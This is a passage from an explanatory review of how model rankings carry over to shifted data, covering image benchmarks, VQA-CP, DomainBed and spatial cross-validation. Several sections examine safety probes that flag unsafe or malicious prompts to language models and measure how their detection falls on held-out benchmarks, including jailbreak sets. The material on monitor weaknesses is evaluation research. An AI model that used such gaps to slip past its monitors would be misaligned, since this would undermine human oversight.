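| ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pre-trained models | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
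| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

For most of these pairs, the points lie almost exactly on a line. On CIFAR-10, models stayed on the same line when the team changed their size, trained them for longer or used as little as 1% of the training data. The fit is much weaker for the wildlife models trained from scratch, where a line explains only about half of the variation in scores.

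The lines are straight on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), as in the earlier comparison of losses on CIFAR-10. This scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For example, a fall of 0.45 on the scale takes models with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% to about 65%, 80% and 88%. The models lose different numbers of percentage points but stay in the same order, as any models exactly on a rising line would.

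### Why the scores might follow a line

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple case. There are two classes, +1 and −1. The items in each class scatter around a centre, μ or −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers according to the sign of θ · x. For an item of class +1, θ · x has a normal distribution with mean θ · μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the classifier's accuracy is

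Φ(θ · μ/(σ‖θ‖)).

In the new data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × (θ · Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier. The second term is each classifier's deviation from that line. In d dimensions, the part of a random direction that points along any fixed weights is typically about 1/√d. The team used 100,000 dimensions in a simulation, which makes this part about 0.003, so the deviations almost vanish.

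This result assumes that Δ is unrelated to the weights. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A shortcut that stops working can have a similar effect without an adversary, because the data then change along a direction that some models rely on more than others.

### Exceptions to the line

The clearest exception in the study is Camelyon17, the *WILDS* task of finding tumours in tissue images from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

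Another exception is random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures, for which R² was only 0.44. When the team gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This fits the simple model above, in which the noise in the new data is a scaled version of the noise in the original data.

Pre-training can also put models on a different line. On the wildlife photographs, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed one line, and networks trained only on those photographs followed another. A model on the lower line can then beat a model on the higher line on the test split but lose to it on new cameras, even if the ranking within each group stays the same.

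### Models that tie on the test split

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Such a procedure may be able to produce a model that transfers, but the developer can't use the test split to identify it. This differs from the case where a model has to use a shortcut to get the best in-distribution score.

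The team trained the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably correlate with their accuracy on any of the altered images tested.

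The networks differed much less under other shifts. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation across networks was only 0.2 points. The rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.47.

In genetics, many variants are so strongly correlated that any one can stand in for its neighbours. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of representatives, using data from mostly British people. All of them performed similarly on other British people, and the predictor with the standard choice of variants did slightly better than the rest. On people the study classed as "non-British", performance varied far more, and the standard choice had no advantage. The rank correlation between the predictors' performance on the two groups was 0.135.

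These results are compatible with the tight linear fits that Miller and colleagues found. Their models ranged from crude to excellent, while the 50 networks had nearly identical scores on the test split, so there was hardly any ranking that could carry over to new data.

### When better test scores go with worse transfer

When models tie on the test split, the choice between them is left to luck, but it would be worse if the higher-scoring model usually performed less well on new data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution). Their main experiment used the tumour images from Camelyon17.

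They started with ten networks that differed only in their original training seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and training for one to ten epochs, or passes over the training data. This gave 1,000 models. They also trained larger groups of last layers with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features.

Among the ordinary models built on the same network, those with higher accuracy on the original hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The differences on the original hospitals were small, and in some plots the pattern was visible only on close inspection. The models trained with the penalty covered a wider range and made the pattern clearer. Both accuracies rose together up to a point, beyond which further gains on the original hospitals came with losses on the new one.

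Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this because of the models they chose. To show how, they replotted their own results using only the models trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks in one plot. The falling trend disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and widely varying accuracy on the new hospital. Many studies also keep only the models with the best in-distribution score, which removes the models that could reveal a trade-off. Testing many architectures may not help, because different architectures can learn similar features.

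The team found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets, but they are not equally strong evidence:

- **Waterbirds:** The trade-off was clear, but the creators of this dataset had deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds in the test images.
- **Research abstracts:** When models sorted abstracts from a later period into 172 subjects, there was again a clear trade-off.
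- **Online comments:** The trade-off was pronounced for fully fine-tuned models that detect toxic comments, but minimal for linear classifiers.
- **Yearbook portraits:** The two scores mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models.

On the fifth dataset, hospital readmissions, the two scores mostly rose together, and choosing a model by its score on later data would have helped only slightly.

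Teney and colleagues show that inverse correlations occur in real data, but they acknowledge that their study does not establish how often. On Camelyon17 they retrained only the last layer, and other methods have since exceeded their best scores on both the original and the new hospitals. The trade-off therefore applied to the models they could produce but was not inherent to the task.

### How large a shift has to be

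Teney and colleagues also prove that a trade-off can arise in linear regression. In their setup, some features have the same relation to the outcome in every dataset, while others are noisy copies of the outcome, and the amount of noise varies between datasets. Adding one of these noisy copies to the model lowers its error on data like the training data, but raises its error on new data if the noise changes enough.

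A small example shows how much is enough. Let the outcome be y = x + ε, where x is a stable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. An unstable feature, s, equals y plus noise with standard deviation α. In the training data α is 0.5, and the best linear prediction from both features is 0.2x + 0.8s. Its expected squared error is

0.04 + 0.64α².

A model that uses only x has an expected squared error of 1, whatever the value of α.

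| Noise in the unstable feature, α | Error using x only | Error using x and s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, as in training | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

When the noise doubles to 1.0, the error of the model with both features more than triples, but that model still beats the other. The ranking reverses only once α passes about 1.22. A benchmark with a mild shift can therefore show a large drop in performance but no change in ranking, even though the winning model relies on an unstable feature.

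### Whether benchmarks with a linear pattern test shortcuts

This possibility weakens one argument that people draw from the linear pattern, that shortcuts must be rare in practice because the best in-distribution models also do best elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, object that most of the benchmarks behind this argument don't change the shortcuts enough to penalise models that use them. They derive conditions under which a new dataset can reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that the linear pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still had the pattern.

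Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis, so a model can learn to look for the tube. If X-rays from a second hospital also show treated patients with tubes, the shortcut works there too, and the model that relies on it most may win on both the test split and the second hospital's X-rays. It would fail on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

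The objection is sound for the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that deployment data usually contain a harmful change in a shortcut. If a developer's deployment data differ from the training data only as mildly as these benchmarks do, the test split is still a good guide to how the models will rank. The lack of a linear relationship between accuracy on the test split and on new data also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests shortcuts. The random noise on CIFAR-10 pictures disrupted that relationship too, and Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

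### Groups of images hidden in the average

Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy do better on a new dataset as a whole, they can do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts by selecting a fixed number of items from the new dataset so that the correlation between the models' in-distribution accuracy and their accuracy on the selected items was as low as possible. They then checked the correlation on models that they had not used for the selection.

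The largest effect was in chest X-rays. The team trained 1,800 networks on four collections and tested them on a fifth, which had 71,433 images. The correlation between accuracy on the test split and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86 across all its images, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them (77%). In PACS, which contains pictures of objects in several artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the test images.

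A model can improve on the whole collection while getting worse on three quarters of it. For example, with invented numbers, if a better in-distribution model loses 2 points of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 20 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 3 points.

Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result. But selecting the images requires the correct labels and the models' answers. The selected chest X-rays also do not correspond to an obvious group of patients. For example, 68% had one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining of the lungs), compared with 61% of the whole collection. A hospital treating all these patients could still reasonably choose the model with the higher overall accuracy, but it should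 check whether that model does worse for patients with particular conditions.

### A change of order among safety probes

In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes to separate safe from unsafe prompts, using the activations of nine language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The prompts came from seven safety benchmarks. For the in-distribution test, they trained on 70% of the prompts and tested on the rest, keeping variants of the same prompt on the same side of the split. They then held out one benchmark at a time.

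Three of the probes differ in ways that matter for the result:

1. The single-layer probe is a linear classifier that reads one layer of the language model. Sim and Park chose the layer using validation data.
2. The optimised multi-layer probe fits a separate linear classifier at every layer, then combines their scores.
3. The class-mean multi-layer probe averages the activations of safe prompts and those of unsafe prompts at each layer. It scores a new prompt by its position along the line between the two averages, then combines the scores from all layers.

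If μ⁺ is the average for safe prompts at some layer and μ⁻ the average for unsafe ones, the class-mean score of a prompt with activations h is

h · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)/‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖.

The table also includes Geometry-Lite, which uses 39 numbers to summarise three kinds of score across the layers, and a neural network that takes as input the changes in activations from layer to layer. The figures are AUCs averaged over the nine language models.

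| Probe | In-distribution test | Left-out benchmarks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 | −0.057 |
| Optimised, multi-layer | 0.954 | 0.889 | −0.065 |
| Neural network on changes between layers | 0.945 | 0.897 | −0.048 |
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 | −0.099 |
| Class-mean, multi-layer | 0.911 | 0.889 | −0.022 |

The single-layer probe beat the class-mean probe by 0.030 on the in-distribution test, but its score fell by 0.077 more on left-out benchmarks, which put the class-mean probe ahead. The class-mean probe did better in 46 of the 63 combinations of language model and left-out benchmark. The optimised multi-layer probe beat the class-mean probe by 0.043 on the in-distribution test, but its score fell by 0.043 more on left-out benchmarks, so the two tied there.

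Geometry-Lite came first on both tests, although its lead was only 0.001 each time. The rank correlation between the two tests across the five probes is about 0.67. A developer who chose by the in-distribution score would have ended up with one of the best probes, but one who picked a single-layer probe over the class-mean method because the latter came last in-distribution would have made the wrong choice.

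### Why the class-mean probe lost less

Sim and Park argue that the optimised classifiers fit the training benchmarks more closely, while the class means capture a difference between safe and unsafe prompts that changes less from one benchmark to another. To test this explanation, they measured the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe prompts, divided by the spread within each class. For the optimised classifiers, this separation was 43% as large on the left-out benchmarks as on the training benchmarks. For the class-mean scores, it was slightly larger on the left-out benchmarks.

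Sim and Park labelled three benchmarks as hard before comparing the methods. On those benchmarks, the optimised classifiers' separation fell from 2.80 to 0.85, while the class-mean scores' separation fell from 1.06 to 0.95. The optimised classifiers lost a large lead but ended up only slightly behind. Part of their fall may be ordinary overfitting, because a classifier with thousands of weights can separate the prompts it was trained on better than new ones, even new ones from the same benchmarks.

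The results for individual benchmarks also limit the conclusion. The class-mean probe beat the optimised multi-layer probe on only three of the seven.

| Left-out benchmark | Class-mean, multi-layer | Optimised, multi-layer |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (hard) | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| ToxicChat (hard) | 0.877 | 0.799 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (hard) | 0.906 | 0.900 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| XSTest | 0.979 | 0.990 |
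| WildJailbreak | 0.920 | 0.965 |
| DoNotAnswer | 0.868 | 0.933 |

The class-mean probe beat the optimised probe by an average of 0.017 across the three hard benchmarks. That lead comes from ToxicChat, the collection of real users' prompts. On the other two benchmarks, the optimised probe was ahead by an average of 0.014.

The two tests also calculate AUC differently. The in-distribution AUC compares prompts from all seven benchmarks with one another, while the AUC for left-out benchmarks is the average of seven separate AUCs. Pooling the benchmarks may raise the AUC of a probe that detects which benchmark a prompt came from, an advantage it wouldn't have in the averaged AUC. Computing the in-distribution AUC separately for each benchmark would show how much of the change in ranking comes from this difference in calculation.

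The results support trying a class-mean probe when the new prompts will differ from the training prompts, but they don't show that simpler probes transfer better in general. The single-layer probe lost more performance than the optimised multi-layer probe, even though it is simpler. Whether Fomin's raw or sparse probes did better on left-out datasets depended on the language model.

### Language-model rankings and the mix of questions

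A change in the mix of questions can reverse the order of two models, even if neither gets better or worse at any kind of question. Suppose model A answers 80% of law questions and 60% of science questions correctly, while model B answers 70% and 72%. A wins by 74.0% to 70.6% on a test where 70% of the questions are about law, but B wins by 71.4% to 66.0% when only 30% are. The order changes when the share of law questions falls below about 55%. Changing the mix could not reverse the order if one model were better at both subjects.

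*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) measured this effect with BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 benchmarks, each labelled by subject, skill and cultural focus. The researchers tested 15 language models with downloadable weights. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) ranked in one order on science questions and the opposite order on questions about art and sports. Some of these pairs may have had scores so close that chance could have reversed their order.

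To isolate the effect of the subject mix, the researchers drew 100 sets of 1,000 questions with each of four methods. One method drew questions at random, another balanced the subjects, and the other two copied the subject mixes of the benchmarks MixEval and Chatbot Arena. A model's average accuracy on English questions varied by 3.4 points across the four methods. When the researchers compared the same model's ranks under two methods, the distributions differed significantly in 53% of comparisons. With 100 sets per method, though, even small shifts in rank can be statistically significant, and the researchers acknowledge that the broad order of the leaderboard can stay the same despite these changes.

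The winner can change when the leaders are close. On a test with balanced subjects, Qwen3-Next-80B came first and Qwen3-30B second, but they swapped places on a test designed for a legal chatbot. On a test designed for a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models kept their places and only the models below them changed order.

### When the order is likely to hold

The range of quality among the models has a large effect on the correlation. Suppose that models' scores on new data scatter around a line with a standard deviation of 0.03 on the probit scale. If the line predicts scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, because the models range from poor to excellent, R² is

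0.5²/(0.5² + 0.03²) = 0.996.

If that standard deviation is only 0.03 in a group of leading models, the same scatter gives an R² of 0.5. If all the scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models change order about 2% of the time in the first group and 25% of the time in the second. An R² of 0.996 for hundreds of models is therefore weak evidence about the order of the top two.

The more transfer gaps vary between models, the larger a lead on the test split must be to hold on new data. The transfer gaps of the 50 image networks had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures. If two models' gaps vary independently by that much around the same average, the difference between the gaps has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. A one-point lead on the test split would then reverse 38% of the time, a five-point lead 7% of the time, and a ten-point lead 0.2% of the time.

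The ranking of models is more stable when they share training data, because models that learn from the same examples tend to pick up the same features and lose the benefit of them together. Teney and colleagues cite a related explanation of the linear pattern by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, in which a weaker model is rarely right about an item that a stronger one gets wrong, so the stronger model is close to being better at every kind of question. Comparisons between models with different training data are riskier. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10, the networks lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test than other models with the same original score. Language models from different companies may differ in the same way.

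A strong shortcut makes the winner on the test split more likely to lose on new data if the shortcut disappears or reverses there, as in the earlier worked example with a source mark. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and 2% in the new data. Ordinary training gave 14% accuracy on the new data, while a model that ignored colour scored about 85%. The simulation is an extreme case, as few real datasets change this much.

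More training data can shrink the advantage of shortcut-resistant methods over ordinary training. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a method designed to ignore colour beat ordinary training on recoloured digits by 5.5 points with 500 training images, but by only 1.5 with 2,000. The paper also argues that such methods have a smaller advantage on benchmarks with subtler shifts, such as DomainBed, a standard collection of image datasets.

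A developer without labels for the new data can still look for signs of the linear pattern. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer on the old and the new data. If agreement on the two datasets follows a line, accuracy probably does too. But *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance on new data, found that these methods failed on datasets with strong shortcuts and worked much better within single categories of pictures, where there wasn't one. If the leading models may share a shortcut, agreement between them is poor evidence that their order will hold, because the shortcut would also make them agree on wrong answers.

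## How can an out-of-distribution test mislead?

A test on new data can also mislead, as happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark for visual question answering. In this task, a model is given a picture and a question about it and picks an answer from more than 1,000 candidates. An older benchmark, VQA v2, rewarded guessing. For example, most of its questions of the form "Is there a ... in the image?" have the answer "yes". VQA-CP divides the same questions differently between training and test data, so that for any given opening words, the answers common in training are rare in the test. A model that had only memorised the usual answers should therefore fail.

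### How random answers beat published methods

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found three faults in the way researchers used VQA-CP:

1. Most methods relied on knowing how its creators had built the split. Answer frequencies in the test data are roughly the inverse of those in the training data, so a method gains by avoiding whatever was common in training.
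2. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and almost everyone chose their settings by the test score.
3. To check that a method still worked on ordinary questions, researchers retrained it on VQA v2. They were then measuring a different model, trained on data with more balanced answers.

To show how much these faults matter, the team built some deliberately useless methods. One counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question openings in the training data, then draws answers at random with those frequencies inverted. Suppose that 90% of the training answers to one kind of question are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no". The method answers "no" 90% of the time, so it is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of these test questions without looking at the pictures. Another method uses an ordinary trained network but never outputs its top-ranked answer.

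| Method | Yes/no questions, VQA-CP test | Number questions, VQA-CP test | Yes/no questions, held-out training data | Yes/no questions, retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 43.0% | 12.2% | 79.5% | 77.7% |
| Same network, first choice forbidden | 82.4% | 27.6% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Random answers beat the best published methods on yes/no questions, where those methods scored 72.8%, and on number questions, where they scored 31.1%. Random answers failed on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, and scored only 31.8% overall, compared with 52.0% for the best published method.

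A slightly more serious method also beat that overall score. It pairs each training question with a random picture and penalises the network for still giving the right answer. With a strong penalty, it scored 55.4% on the VQA-CP test, but its accuracy on held-out training data was 54.2%, ten points below the ordinary network's. Retraining on VQA v2 nearly hid this loss, since the difference there was less than three points. A weaker penalty raised accuracy on the remaining questions by two points and lowered it by about as much on held-out training data. Teney, Kafle and colleagues think this may be a real improvement in generalisation. Some published methods may also have made real progress on these questions, but their overall scores don't show it.

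### Choosing settings without seeing the new source

Researchers who tuned on the VQA-CP test data faced a practical difficulty. Every training method has settings to choose, and validation data from the training sources may favour the wrong ones for a new source. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. They compare three ways:

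- **Validation data from the training sources.** The developer sets aside some items from every training source and picks the settings with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new source resembles the old ones.
- **Leaving out one training source at a time.** The developer picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the omitted sources, then retrains on all of them. This assumes that the new source comes from the same population of sources.
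- **Validation data from the test source.** Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 looks at such data, but they do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark.

DomainBed is a testbed that gives every method the same networks, data and number of attempts. Its experiments compared plain training, which minimises the average error over all training examples, with eight methods designed to work on new sources. Some of these methods give more weight to the sources with the largest errors, and others push the network towards features that look alike in every source. The experiments covered seven image collections and involved training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy on the left-out sources.

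| Settings chosen on | Plain training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data from the training sources | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Left-out training sources | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Validation data from the test source | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

In DomainBed, no specialised method beat plain training by more than a point. On four of the collections, plain training also beat the best earlier published results. On Office-Home, which mixes artworks, clip art and photographs of household objects, it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. But DomainBed used a larger network and more careful tuning than many of the earlier papers, so the older methods might have improved by as much with the same changes.

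Which method scores higher can depend on the validation data developers use to choose the settings. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for learning features that support the same classifier in every data source. On Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from source to source, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5% when both used validation data from the test source. With validation data from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. Across all seven collections, IRM led by 69.2% to 68.9% with test-source validation, but only because of Colored MNIST. On the other six, plain training was ahead by an average of 1.8 points.

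Some researchers still defend choosing settings on data from the test source. *Moment Alignment* (2025) calls this more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first trying it on at least a small sample of local data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) agrees that such a sample makes sense, but objects that a developer who has used the new source can no longer claim that the model generalises to an unseen one. A hospital with 200 labelled scans can reasonably choose settings on them. But then the competing methods should also be free to train on those scans, and the result doesn't predict what will happen at a hospital without labelled scans.

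Choosing settings by their results on the test source may have a modest direct benefit. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured gains of 0.07 to 1.26 points on two large image collections. When the same settings had to be used for three test sources, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%.

### Test sources that were in the pre-training data

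Later work found larger differences between methods, but it also used networks pre-trained on far more data. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from a version of CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million web images and their captions. Without further training, CLIP averaged 71.5% on five of DomainBed's collections. Plain training lowered this to 65.5%, while the best specialised method, CLIPood, raised it to 78.1%. Plain training had therefore destroyed some of what CLIP could already do. CLIPood deliberately keeps the network close to its starting point, so much of its lead over plain training may come from preserving CLIP's existing abilities rather than from learning more from the training sources.

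Teterwak and colleagues then divided the test images by how closely CLIP had matched each one to its correct label before any further training. CLIPood's accuracy was 84.7% on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. Some difference was inevitable because the second group contained the images that were harder for CLIP. Even networks trained on the test sources fell from 91.0% to 75.8%, but CLIPood's drop was nearly twice as large. Rankings can also depend on the rest of the training recipe, according to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), so DomainBed's near-tie for specialised methods may not hold under other recipes.

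Pre-training can also expose a model to the kind of data later used to test it. Researchers have long used sketches and paintings as out-of-distribution tests for models trained on photographs, but web images include plenty of both. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained one CLIP network on 57 million photographs and another on a random sample of web images of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. On sketches, paintings and similar pictures, the photograph-only network scored 17.8% and the web-trained network 39.6%. On photographs, the photograph-only network scored slightly higher, 39.7% to 37.0%. When the researchers replaced 13 million of its photographs with sketches and paintings, accuracy on such pictures rose to 40.8%. More than half of the web-trained network's apparent ability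 to handle new styles therefore came from training on those styles.

Yu and colleagues found signs of the same problem in the networks that DomainBed used, which were pre-trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on left-out sources, while training the whole network gave 65.5%. Most of the accuracy came from the ImageNet features, and adapting them to the training sources reduced it. With a network pre-trained without labels, training only the last layer gave 43.4%, while training the whole network gave 57.3%. The ranking of ten methods changed when the team reran them under stricter rules.

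A left-out source can also be too similar to the training data, even when pre-training plays no part, as with AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin warns that when datasets share a collection method, leaving one out for testing understates how much performance drops in deployment.

### How uncertain is an average over 17 sources?

Fomin's benchmark has 105,034 prompts, so the published 95% interval for the probe's AUC on left-out datasets is narrow, from 0.911 to 0.915. That interval describes the uncertainty from sampling prompts within these datasets. A developer who wants to know how the probe would do on other datasets has only 17 observations.

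The probe's accuracy on them ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. The standard error of the mean is 16.4/√17 = 4.0 points. With 17 observations, a 95% interval extends 2.12 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 72% to 89%. For the accuracy on one new dataset, the margin is

2.12 × 16.4 × sqrt(1 + 1/17) = 36 points.

| What is uncertain | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
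|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on more prompts from the same datasets | 81.8% | 81.6% to 82.0% |
| Mean accuracy over datasets of this kind | 80.6% | 72% to 89% |
| Accuracy on one new dataset | 80.6% | 45% to 100% |
| Mean detection rate over wholly malicious datasets | 73.2% | 51% to 95% |

Adding more prompts from the same datasets would narrow only the first interval. Reducing the margin of error for the mean from eight points to two would take about 260 datasets.

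These intervals are rough for several reasons. Any two of the probes share 15 of their 16 training datasets, so their results are not independent. The accuracies also measure different things: the detection rate on the six wholly malicious datasets, the share of prompts the probe did not flag on the five harmless ones, and a mixture of the two on the rest. The last row of the table avoids this mixture but uses only six datasets. Most importantly, Fomin gathered public datasets rather than drawing them at random from all possible sources, so no formula can determine how well they represent the prompts that a company will receive.

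The margins of error published in DomainBed don't account for how much accuracy varies between styles of picture. Plain training scored 85.7 ± 0.5% on PACS, but the 0.5 comes from repeating the experiment on the same four styles. Accuracy on those styles ranged from 78.0% to 97.8%, which would give a 95% margin of about 15 points for the average over new styles. A comparison between two methods can be more precise, because both are tested on the same styles and much of the variation cancels.

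### Harder items, wrong labels and a different mix of classes

A model's score can fall on a new source even if it transfers perfectly, because the new items may be harder, as Engstrom and colleagues found for the rebuilt ImageNet test. A comparison with a model trained on the new source, like the one in *WILDS*, can reveal this. Teterwak and colleagues report such a comparison for CLIPood's two lowest-scoring collections. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles, CLIPood scored 63.6%, and a network that had also trained on the test styles reached only 70.4%. On TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, the figures were 58.5% and 92.4%. Better transfer could therefore add about seven points on DomainNet and up to 34 on TerraIncognita, even though CLIPood's scores on the two are similar. The 92.4% may be too high, since it comes from a random split that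 can put similar shots from one camera in both the training and test sets.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. Suppose that a two-class test has 10% of its labels wrong at random. A model that gives the right answer 95% of the time will agree with

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%

of the labels, and will seem to have lost nine points. When Teterwak and colleagues looked at the images that CLIP matched worst to their labels, they found so many mistakes that they discarded the whole group. It made up 12.4% of VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older datasets, and 7.6% of DomainNet. Some of the discarded images had correct labels, so these shares are not error rates.

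A different mix of classes can also change accuracy, as in the capsule study. Fomin's probe averaged 93.5% accuracy on harmless datasets and 73.2% on malicious ones. At those rates, its accuracy would be 91.5% on a source with 90% harmless prompts and 75.2% on a source with 10% harmless prompts.

### Maps and the dispute over spatial cross-validation

Sometimes the test data differ more from the training data than the deployment data will. Ecologists have argued over this for years. They measure a quantity such as forest biomass at a limited number of places, train a model to predict it from satellite and climate data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. Nearby places tend to be alike, so a random split gives most test points a close neighbour in the training data.

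Ploton and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, modelled forest biomass using an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. Their model appeared to predict more than half of the variation in biomass when tested on a random split, but almost none when test points were kept far from training points. Roberts and colleagues (2017) had already recommended keeping whole blocks of data together, though they warned that this can exaggerate a model's errors by testing it on conditions absent from its training data.

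Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, tested this objection in a simulation. They treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 training points, trained a random forest, and compared its real error over the whole map with several estimates of that error. They repeated this 500 times for each way of placing the points.

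Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points were spread over the whole area and too optimistic when they were clustered. The two spatial methods were too pessimistic in every case, and the one that ignored all training points within 350 km of the test point severely overestimated the error. Only a separate random sample of the mapped area gave unbiased estimates throughout.

The test is pessimistic because it uses much longer distances than the map requires. If 500 points are scattered at random over this area, the average place on the map is about 28 km from the nearest one. A test that requires a distance of at least 350 km measures how well the model would do in a region with no data, rather than how accurate this map is. A circle of that radius also covers a quarter of the whole area, so the test can remove much of the training data.

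Wadoux and colleagues conclude that nobody should use spatial cross-validation to assess a map. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reply that this goes too far. They agree that a random sample of the mapped area is best, but researchers often can't collect one, and the points they already have are often clustered. They repeated the simulation and added two cases, one with moderately uneven sampling and one in which the model had to map a region with no training points. They also tried a method that splits the data so that the distances from test points to training points match the distances from mapped locations to training points. It gave reliable estimates in every case except the empty region, where even the spatial methods were too optimistic. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop this method, so they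 have a stake in its success, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on their software.

Both sides accept that random splits overstate the accuracy of models trained on clustered data, but they disagree about what to do without a fresh sample. Linnenbrink and colleagues have the better argument, because the right separation between training and test data depends on where people will use the predictions. Their result for the empty region also shows that even a strict split can overstate accuracy. If the new region differs from everything in the data, no split of the existing data can reproduce that difference.

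### The next source and deliberate attackers

A model may do well on one new source, but its score on a later source from the same population is as likely to be lower as higher. Testing on more sources reduces the chance that the next score will be lower than all the earlier ones. After 17 sources, that chance is one in 18. But these odds hold only if future sources resemble the tested ones, and a new kind of attack or a change in how people use a product can suddenly make them differ.

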